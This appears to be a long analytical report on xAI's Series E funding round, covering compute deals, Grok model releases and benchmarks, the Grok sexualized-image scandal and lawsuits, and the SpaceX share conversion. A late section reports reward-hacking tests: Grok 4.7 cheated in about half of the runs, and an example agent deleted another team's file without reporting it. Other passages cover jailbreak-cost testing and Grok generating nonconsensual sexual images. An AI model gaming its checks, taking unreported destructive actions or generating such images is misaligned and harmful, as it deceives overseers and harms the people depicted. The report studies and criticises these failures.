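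The companies soon expanded the deal to include part of Colossus II. Anthropic planned to use GB200s there from June, mostly to answer requests from Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If neither side ends the agreement early, Anthropic will pay nearly $45 billion by May 2029, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Fifteen months of rent at the full rate would equal what xAI and X spent on buildings and equipment from 2023 to 2025.

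The deal is strong evidence that xAI had more computing capacity than it needed at the time. SpaceX, xAI's new owner, rented about a third of xAI's running capacity to a competitor four months after xAI told the public in January that it had a "decisive compute advantage". SpaceX described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" and said it expected to sign more like it.

Musk gave a more favorable explanation, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). He said he was comfortable renting out Colossus I because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus II. This makes technical sense because Colossus I has three kinds of chip, most of them from an older generation, while Colossus II has large clusters of newer ones. When a big model is trained on mismatched chips, the faster ones often have to wait for the slower ones. Answering customers'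 requests, which is mainly what Anthropic wanted the chips for, is easier to divide among different kinds.

xAI also did not have to shrink its training to make room for Anthropic. By mid-June Colossus II alone had about twice the capacity that both sites had when xAI announced the Series E. Even after Anthropic took some of it, xAI probably had more computing power for Grok than it had in January.

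But other companies' share has kept growing. Google's contract with SpaceX covers 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026. If they are similar to those at Colossus II, they equal about 278,000 H100s. Together with Colossus I, that would be about 40% of the two Memphis sites' June capacity, not counting the GB200s that Anthropic uses at Colossus II. SpaceX may have added some of Google's chips after June, which would make the share smaller.

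For the Series E investors, the agreement supports xAI's valuation in one respect, because it shows that rivals would pay a great deal for data centers that xAI had built quickly. But it also suggests that Grok was not yet popular enough to keep those data centers busy, which weakens the case for the valuation.

SpaceX could give notice to end the arrangement and take back Colossus I if demand for Grok grew. Musk also said the company reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

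## What came of the Grok models the money was meant to fund?

Grok 5, the model that xAI was training when it announced the Series E, had not come out by early December 2026. xAI released a series of Grok 4 updates instead. In August one of them came within two points of the top model on an independent index, but by the end of October Grok trailed models from five other companies. Problems with xAI's training methods and software were probably a bigger obstacle than money, and the departure of all of Musk's co-founders may have made them worse.

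### What xAI promised

In January xAI said that Grok 5 was "currently in training" and that the company was working on new products for consumers and businesses. It gave no release date. At a Baron Capital conference on 14 November 2025, Musk had said that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would understand text, images, video and sound, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, the ability to match people at most kinds of thinking. The plan at the time was to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

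The plans kept growing after that deadline passed. On 8 April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. On 4 August he told SpaceX's investors that the company planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years, hoping to make the world's best AI engineer. This suggests that xAI had not settled on a final design in January. It does not prove that xAI had started again, because developers can add data late in training.

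### What came out instead

| Date in 2026 | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 April | Grok 4.3 | Better at office tasks than Grok 4.20 |
| By 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 1.5-trillion-parameter base model, with data from the coding tool Cursor |
| 11 August | Grok Bot | A product for conversation and office work |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | More training on top of Grok 4.5 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | A larger base model and longer reinforcement learning |
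| November and December | Grok 4.8 | Test versions only |

Grok 4.3 scored 321 Elo points higher than Grok 4.20 on a test of office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a lead of that size means Grok 4.3 should win about six out of seven comparisons with Grok 4.20.

Grok 4.5 was a bigger step. Musk said on 28 June that SpaceX and Tesla were testing it privately and that its performance was close to, and might exceed, that of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Its base model was three times the size of the model then running Grok on X, but a quarter of the size Musk had announced for Grok 5.

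A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Engineers then improve it in shorter stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

xAI made Grok 4.6 mostly by improving these later stages. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company first gave the model a longer run of supplemental training, on engineering data and on text that AI models had written. It then had Grok 4.5 write new examples for fine-tuning and used automatic checks to remove the bad ones. Reinforcement learning followed, on tasks that included coding, office work and computer-aided design.

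In June Musk had also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI released a model in each of the next three months, but Grok 4.6 built on Grok 4.5, and no general release followed in October or November. Grok 4.8 didn't enter reinforcement learning until around 10 November, and several versions were still in testing in early December.

xAI did better on its promise of new products. Hall (2026), in an article about Grok 4.6 for the technology site 9to5Mac, mentioned the launch of Grok Bot the day before. The company also offered a coding product, Grok Build. However, the January promise was so vague that almost any launch would have met it.

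### Close to the leaders in August, far behind in October

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines the results of several tests into a single score. In July, Grok 4.5 ranked fourth with a score of 54, 16 points higher than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored one point higher than Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.

A month later, Grok 4.6 scored 61, which Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. It was also cheap, at $0.84 per test task. Axios wrote in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that Musk had "muscled" his way back into AI's elite.

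The comeback lasted only until 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with harder tests of coding and science. Developers cannot see the questions or answers for 60% of it, so they are less likely to train a model on them, even by accident. Grok 4.6 scores 31 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. Scores from the two versions should not be compared, because the tests changed and the model had not become worse since August.

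The fairest comparison is therefore between models scored on version 5. The table gives selected scores from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* on 30 October, using each model's best setting.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 | not given |
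| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | 46 | $3.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 35 | $6.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | $0.60 |

Grok 4.7 scored 24 points less than the leader and one point less than Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost a fifteenth as much to run. Grok had also lost its price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, about a fifth of Grok's cost.

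The leaders then moved further ahead. On 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If Grok 4.7's score had not changed, it was 30 points behind first place.

xAI's own figures make Grok 4.7 look much stronger. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three. It does particularly well in legal work, with 19.6% against 6.7% for Fable 5.1, and in electrical engineering. But GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model. The same announcement compares Grok with the newer GPT-6 Astra on office work, yet leaves Astra out of the main table.

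Newer rivals explain only part of Grok's fall. In August, Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of Grok 4.6. Each developer then released one upgrade, and by the end of October Fable 5.1 was 15 points ahead of Grok 4.7. The new tests must account for much of that change, because xAI's own September results show the two models fairly close.

The old index may have overstated Grok's ability, or the new one may give more weight to tasks Grok does badly. Training on public test questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Grok 4.6 had also done well on one of Artificial Analysis' private tests, which measures long office tasks. Grok 4.7's clearest weakness was in long command-line tasks. xAI reported a score of 38% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests these, against 57.9% for Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro later reached 67%.

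### Musk's forecast for Grok 5

On 10 November a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said Grok 4.8 was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, as 新智元 reported. He thought Grok 5 should be able to surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

Musk's view of Grok 4.8 is credible because he had an incentive to praise his own model, although the model had not yet undergone most of its reinforcement learning. His forecast is less credible. It implies that Grok 5 will arrive between 10 January and 10 February 2027, more than nine months after the original deadline, and he had already broken his June promise to release models monthly.

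Even if the forecast proves right, Grok 5 may not lead. Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Opus 5.5 by about six points within two weeks of Musk's answer, so a model that only just beat Opus 5.5 would have been well short of first place before the end of November.

### The co-founders leave

Eleven people founded xAI with Musk, and all of them had left by the end of March 2026. Four left before SpaceX bought the company. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, both senior researchers, announced their departures within about a day of each other in February, the week after the merger. The other five left over the next seven weeks.

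Musk reorganized the company in February into four groups. One worked on the Grok chatbot and its voice feature, another on coding, a third on images and video, and the last on Macrohard, the project to automate office work. He said the change was meant to make the company faster and had required parting with some people. In March he wrote that xAI had been built wrong the first time and was being rebuilt from the foundations.

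That was two months after investors valued xAI at $230 billion. They were funding a team as well as chips, but by spring every founder except Musk had left. The merger may have made leaving easier, because it turned the founders' xAI stock into shares of a company that was about to go public.

### The $60 billion purchase of Cursor

SpaceX also bought talent and data. In April 2026 it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it had completed the purchase by August. The price was three times the Series E and more than a quarter of the $230 billion valuation investors had given xAI, including X.

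Programmers use Cursor to ask models for changes to their code, then keep, correct or reject the results. Records of those choices could help improve Grok because they can show a model what useful work looks like, which ordinary internet text rarely does. Cursor also had paying customers to whom xAI could offer Grok, and engineers who had built coding agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little help.

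xAI was using Cursor's data by June, when it added some to the training of Grok 4.5. That model's 16-point gain is encouraging, but it also had a new base model and more reinforcement learning, so the gain cannot be credited to Cursor alone. Cursor's own coding test gives a sober view of the result. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on it in September, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Grok was still behind Anthropic on a test that its own parent company controlled.

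### Was money, staff or method the limit?

The best argument that a lack of money held Grok back is Grok 5's size. Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text. On the same text, a six-trillion-parameter model would need about four times as much compute as Grok 4.5's base model, and a ten-trillion-parameter model almost seven times as much. Developers can reduce this by using only part of the model for each word, but Grok 5 would still be expensive to train.

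However, xAI's owner, SpaceX, did not appear to lack money or chips. While Grok 5 was in training, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs and paid $60 billion for Cursor. Even if it paid in stock, it could have sold new shares for cash and bought chips instead. A shortage of the newest chips may have slowed Grok 5 at times, but SpaceX chose to use much of its capacity for other things.

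The evidence on staff is mixed. The last founders left in the quarter when Grok 5 was due, and losing people who understand a training system can easily delay a large model. According to 新智元, engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and SpaceX's Starship rocket helped rebuild xAI's systems, which suggests xAI had too few engineers of its own who could do the work.

But Grok improved fastest after the founders had gone. Its score on the old index rose from 38 to 61 between April and August. People who had already left may deserve some of the credit, because a new model takes months to prepare. Slow progress may also have caused the departures, since Musk reorganized the company when he was unhappy with its progress.

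The evidence that xAI's methods played a role is stronger. Musk said that a rewrite of xAI's software was one reason Grok 4.8 took longer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with its own systems written in C and C++. It also revised its fine-tuning examples. Musk later put the rewrite at six to eight months.

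This explanation suits Musk because it presents the delay as work that will soon bring results. But the rewrite could have been a mistake, since rivals use or replace the same software without such a long delay. Either way, xAI spent the time changing how it trains models, and more money would not necessarily have shortened the delay.

Artificial Analysis' results provide some evidence independent of Musk. Users can set a model's effort level, which mainly determines how long it reasons before answering. The figures below are from the end of October.

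| Model | Score at low effort | Score at best setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 31 | 35 | 4 |

At low effort, Grok 4.7 was only four points behind its rivals. Almost all of the gap arose because the rivals gained more from extra reasoning time. Going from high effort to the highest setting lowered Grok's score by a point and raised the cost of each task by $1.33. Models learn to use long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so this pattern suggests a weakness in how xAI trained Grok. A shortage of computing during that training may also have contributed, because reinforcement learning on tasks that last for hours uses a great many chips.

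Training methods therefore seem the most likely limit, with staff turnover a plausible contributing cause, since staff choose and run those methods. xAI could use the Series E money to buy chips within months, but could not acquire a working training system as quickly. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor suggests that Musk had reached a similar view.

### Why the money cannot be traced past February

xAI received $19.4 billion from the Series E by 2 February 2026, when SpaceX bought it. In the first quarter, the AI segment spent about $2.8 billion a month on operations and equipment. At that rate, xAI spent roughly $3 billion between New Year and the merger, so unless it had used a lot of the money in 2025 or to repay debts, most of the Series E cash was still unspent when SpaceX took over.

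After that, the cash belonged to a group with many other sources of money. Starlink was making a profit, and SpaceX borrowed $20 billion in March, listed on the stock market in June and collected rent from Anthropic. SpaceX reports how much its AI segment spends but not where that money comes from, so its accounts don't show how much of the remaining Series E money went to AI.

Musk first mentioned Grok 4.5's base model in late May, almost four months after the merger. The Series E may have paid for part of its training and some of the work on Grok 5, but SpaceX's other money may have too. The investors' $20 billion helped xAI keep building until the merger, but Grok's progress in the summer and the failure to release Grok 5 cannot be attributed to that money alone.

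## Did Grok's safety record matter to the investors?

There is no public evidence that any Series E investor asked xAI for safety conditions or paid less because Grok was making sexualized images of real people. The scandal came too late to affect most of the money, since investors had paid $13.5 billion by the end of 2025, when the feature that caused it was two days old. Tesla and the investors who paid in January had more opportunity to object, but they accepted the same price of $75.46 a share.

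### How Grok came to undress people on X

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that altered real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which Newswav reprinted. People used it to show strangers undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, has sued xAI over sexual images of her, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She says that around 2 January she found comments from several accounts on a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab, asking Grok for sexual images. She says Grok's account posted the images under the photo, including some without her hijab. When she reported them, X allegedly hid them from her but left them visible to other users. No court has yet ruled on her claims.

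The complaint cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. xAI announced the Series E on 6 January in a statement that also promoted its image and video generator.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks against undressing people on 14 January. The first change reduced the abuse but did not end it. Oh still found more than 1,500 harmful images per hour after it took effect, though her definition may have changed. Free users could allegedly still make the images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. The Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after the second change, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

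### How many images were there?

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualized images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million images is about 3 million, or 190 a minute.

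CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. That estimate implies only about 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error could make it a fifth too high or too low. The sampling error for the 3 million estimate is about 1%.

There is more doubt about what CCDH counted. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or try to determine consent. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves, so the 3 million is not a count of nonconsensual images. Even if only one in ten was nonconsensual, Grok would have made about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

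The New York Times (2026) also analyzed the images and found that Grok produced more sexualized deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images) in a few days than other websites had in their collections.

### What regulators did

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the images broke their laws. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its investigation within a week of the Series E announcement. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X responded by warning that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

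Ofcom's maximum fine would be about $320 million if it were based on the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI segment, or about $1.9 billion if Ofcom could count all of SpaceX's revenue.

Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. It was also monitoring how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content, and remained concerned even though X was responding faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

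Minnesota went further than investigating and, from 1 August 2026, banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexual images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported xAI. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). An appeals court has since paused the ban while xAI appeals.

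### The lawsuits

SpaceX's prospectus names three lawsuits over the images:

| Filed in 2026 | Who is suing | Court | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Jane Doe, for a proposed class | Federal court, Northern California | Damages and a court order |
| 16 March | Jane Doe 1 and others, for a proposed class | Federal court, Northern California | Damages and a court order |
| 24 March | The city of Baltimore | Baltimore City Circuit Court | Penalties, a court order or both |

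The two California suits against xAI are for negligence and strict liability, among other claims. Under strict liability, xAI would owe damages even if it had been careful. Baltimore is suing xAI, X and SpaceX under its consumer protection rules. The companies said they would defend themselves vigorously.

The rulings reported so far are procedural. A federal judge in California has twice ruled against xAI in a proposed class action by women whom Grok showed in sexual situations. The case is probably one of the two class actions in the prospectus. In July the judge let the women keep their names secret, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

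More suits have followed. A proposed class action filed in August alleges that xAI reuses Grok's sexual images, including images of child abuse, to train the model, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Al-Khatahtbeh sued on 18 November.

Her case depends on who made the images. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so it would help xAI if a court treated the images as its users' work. In her complaint, she argues that a prompt is only a request, and that xAI's own product made and posted the images. She also says xAI failed to use common safeguards, such as filters that check each request and each finished image.

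Al-Khatahtbeh wants a court to order xAI to remove reported images within 72 hours and to refuse requests to undress identifiable people. She also seeks damages under a California law that allows $1,500 to $50,000 for each violation, or up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice.

The total cost to xAI is very hard to predict. If courts awarded $1,500 for one in ten of CCDH's 3 million images, the bill would be $450 million. It could be far lower, because the California law covers sexually explicit material and many of the images showed people in bikinis. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, almost certainly for other cases, since nobody had yet sued over the images.

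### xAI's safety framework and how Grok did on outside tests

xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025. It concentrates on two dangers, people using Grok to help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. Before releasing a model, xAI would check that it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally.

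Both limits are loose. If a model answers one restricted request in 20 at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that is dishonest 49% of the time would meet the other limit. Neither limit concerns sexual images, so xAI could have met both and still released the feature that caused the scandal.

Outside testers have mostly measured how Grok behaves, which is better evidence of its safety than xAI's promises in the framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used a Stanford benchmark to compare how eight developers' models handle risky requests. Grok 4 came last, averaging 0.40 out of 1. The next lowest, DeepSeek's R1, scored 0.48, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.90. Grok also came last in content safety, the category closest to the image scandal,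 with 0.51.

These results were available while investors were deciding whether to buy Series E shares. They showed that Grok refused far fewer risky requests than its main competitors. Investors could not have predicted this particular scandal from them, because the benchmark tests text.

A later test bears more directly on the dangers in xAI's framework. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt to break them, and the testers found no broadly effective method that cost less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. The most secure model cost over a hundred times as much to break as the least secure.

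### Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's tests

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's score as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

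| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
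| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise because the test had only 25 scenarios. If Grok behaved the same way every time it repeated a scenario, its true rate could be from about 31% to 71%. Its differences from the weakest open-weight model and from Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Grok and the leading models is much too large for that.

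Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Reward hacking often comes from reinforcement learning, which can encourage cheating if it earns a high score. xAI had extended this stage of training for Grok 4.7, which may have made the problem worse. But OpenAI and Anthropic also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and their newest models rarely cheated, so xAI could probably have done much better.

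xAI released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, so the Series E investors could not have known about this result. But it shows that Grok was still well behind its main rivals on at least one important measure of safety almost a year after most of the investors paid.

### What the investors knew when they paid

| Date | Grok and X | The money |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the image feature | |
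| 31 December | | Investors hold $13.5 billion of Series E shares |
| 6 January 2026 | Grok is making thousands of sexualized images an hour | xAI announces the round |
| 14 January | X adds technical blocks | |
| 16 January | | Tesla agrees to invest $2 billion |
| 22 January | CCDH's estimate becomes public | |
| 23 January | Jane Doe sues | |
| By 2 February | | Investors have bought another $5.9 billion of shares |

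The payments made by New Year don't show how investors viewed the images, but those investors did have earlier warnings. Grok had scored poorly on the Stanford benchmark. On 5 December, two weeks before the reported closing date, the European Commission also fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million for breaking rules on online platforms, partly because it found X's blue checkmarks deceptive. The fine was unrelated to Grok, but it showed that X's conflicts with regulators could cost xAI money.

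The investors who paid in January provide better evidence of whether Grok's safety record mattered, though some had probably signed binding agreements in December and could not easily have withdrawn. Tesla could still have declined, because it signed ten days after the announcement, when Ofcom was already investigating. But Musk runs Tesla, so its decision is weak evidence of how an independent investor would have reacted.

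The unchanged price of $75.46 a share is also weak evidence that investors were indifferent to the scandal. An investor who expected it to cost xAI $1 billion in fines and damages could still have paid that price, because $1 billion is 0.4% of the $250 billion post-money valuation, or about 30 cents a share.

The investors' public silence doesn't prove that they were indifferent, either. Large investors usually raise complaints in private, and any safety conditions could be in agreements that xAI never published. Some may have pressed xAI to restrict the feature. A contract that required safety tests, or an investor that pulled out and gave the images as its reason, would be better evidence of concern, but neither has come to light.

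### Can shareholders restrain an AI developer?

Investors have a financial reason to care about safety, because fines, damages and bans reduce the value of their shares. Before they pay, they can make independent testing a condition of the deal.

Fidelity, QIA and MGX had a further reason to care about Grok's safety record because they owned shares in xAI's competitors. A scandal at xAI could lead to strict laws that make all their AI investments less profitable. An investor with a stake in the whole industry should want xAI to avoid that risk, even if xAI itself would gain from taking it.

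But shareholders do not bear all the harm a company causes. Suppose a company worth $250 billion considers releasing a model that has a 90% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $250 billion, so on average they gain $20 billion from the release. Society as a whole, including the shareholders, loses $55 billion on average. Well-informed shareholders who cared only about money would still vote for the release.

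The scandal over Grok's sexualized images cost xAI little compared with its $250 billion valuation. X's advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $100 million lower than a year earlier, and the scandal may not have caused all of that fall. The women in the images suffered most of the harm, and investors would lose money over it only if courts or regulators made xAI pay.

The Series E investors also had little power over xAI. Their shares carried about 3% of the preferred votes, and demand for the round was so strong that xAI raised $5 billion more than its target. An investor that insisted on safety conditions could have lost its place to one that did not.

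Several of the investors had other reasons not to press xAI on safety. Nvidia earns money when xAI buys more chips, whether or not Grok is safe. Baron Capital had made much of its profit from Musk's companies and would have risked a valuable relationship by criticizing him. Investors may also push a developer to put speed ahead of safety, since those who paid 72 times revenue needed very fast growth and safety tests can delay a product.

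Public anger and the threat of legal action are a more likely explanation than investor pressure for the changes xAI made in January. X restricted the feature within 11 days of introducing it, after protests around the world, and added the technical blocks after Ofcom opened its investigation. Investors may also have applied pressure in private, but they would have had much less reason to without regulators and lawsuits that could make xAI pay for harm to other people.

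## What did the Series E investors end up owning?

On 2 February 2026, less than four weeks after xAI announced the round, SpaceX bought the company with its own stock. Each Series E share, which had cost $75.46, became what is now 0.7165 of a SpaceX common share. At SpaceX's June listing price of $135, that was worth $96.73, a gain of 28%. The investors lost their liquidation preference in the exchange and could not start selling until August.

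### Why did SpaceX buy xAI?

In its first prospectus, from May, SpaceX (2026) gave its plans for computing in orbit as one reason for the purchase. It argued that reusable rockets and large-scale satellite manufacturing would let it launch satellites for AI computing quickly and cheaply. xAI would contribute its AI development, and SpaceX its launches and communications network.

The plans for data centers in orbit do not fully explain the purchase. SpaceX launches satellites for paying customers, so it could have launched xAI's data centers without owning the company. The merger helped xAI's finances long before any data center could reach orbit. xAI was spending fast enough to use up the whole round within months, and in March SpaceX replaced xAI's expensive debt with a much cheaper bank loan.

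### How the shares converted

The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. According to SpaceX, every xAI share, common or preferred, converted into 0.1433 SpaceX shares. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, which raised the number to 0.7165 without changing the value of the holding.

Dividing $75.46 by 0.7165 gives $105.32, the split-adjusted price at which the merger valued SpaceX stock. That is also the Series E investors' break-even price.

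The xAI shares sold in the round became about 184 million SpaceX shares. The investors, who together had owned about 8% of xAI, now owned about 1.4% of a much larger company. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor then reduced that percentage slightly. *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) estimated that the all-stock deal would dilute shareholders by about 3.5%.

The merger also had a cash alternative of $75.46 a share, the same as the Series E price. But SpaceX offered the cash only to "eligible service providers", such as xAI's employees, and not for Series E shares. A fund that had bought in December and wanted cash in February had to take SpaceX stock and wait to sell it.

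### What happened to the liquidation preference?

SpaceX cancelled all of xAI's preferred stock and issued common stock in its place, so the Series E investors lost their claim to be paid $75.46 a share before common shareholders.

It is unclear whether a merger between two companies that Musk controlled counted as a sale that triggered the preference. If it did, the merger satisfied the preference exactly, because each Series E share became SpaceX stock that the deal valued at $75.46. This may be one reason for the price. At a lower price, Series E investors could have argued that they were owed more than other shareholders, and a single exchange ratio for everyone would have been harder to defend.

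For the next four months, the investors also ranked behind SpaceX's own preferred shareholders, who had first claim to about $6.5 billion. That mattered little in a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The claim ended in June, when the listing converted SpaceX's preferred stock into common stock too.

The investors had traded the protection of their liquidation preference for a stake in a more diversified company. If xAI had stayed independent, its value could have fallen a long way before they lost money in a sale. As SpaceX shareholders, they would lose money if the stock fell below $105.32, but they owned part of Starlink, which was already profitable, and depended much less on Grok. An xAI listing would probably have ended the preference anyway, so the trade was reasonable for anyone who believed SpaceX's valuation.

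### How much did the investors make?

SpaceX sold 555.6 million new shares at $135 each, as it confirmed in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The $75 billion sale was the largest stock market listing ever. The offering valued SpaceX at $1.78 trillion, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026).

HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the stock closed at $161.11 on its first day. It closed at $192.50 on its second. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) reported that it ended the week 37% above the listing price. The 30 June price in the table comes from the reported value of Nvidia's stake.

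| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of one former Series E share | Gain on $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32 | $75.46 | 0% |
| 11 June, listing price | $135.00 | $96.73 | 28% |
| 12 June | $161.11 | $115.44 | 53% |
| 15 June | $192.50 | $137.93 | 83% |
| 18 June | about $185 | about $133 | about 76% |
| 30 June | about $170 | about $122 | about 61% |

The $19.4 billion that investors put into the Series E was worth $24.9 billion at the listing price and about $31 billion at the end of June.

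The June prices are a poor guide to what the investors' holdings are worth now. SpaceX's stock tumbled in an AI "meltdown" after November's midterm elections, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026). Forbes put Musk's fortune at about $890 billion in early December, down from more than $1 trillion when SpaceX listed. Nearly all of it is in SpaceX and Tesla, so his two stakes together were probably worth less than in June, but the total does not show how much of the fall came from SpaceX.

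Earlier investors in xAI made far larger percentage gains than the Series E investors, who had put in the most money. Every series converted at the same ratio, but the earlier investors had paid less per share. At the listing price, Series D buyers had 2.6 times their money, Series C buyers had 4.5 times, and Series A buyers, who had paid $1.00 a share, had 97 times.

### When could they sell?

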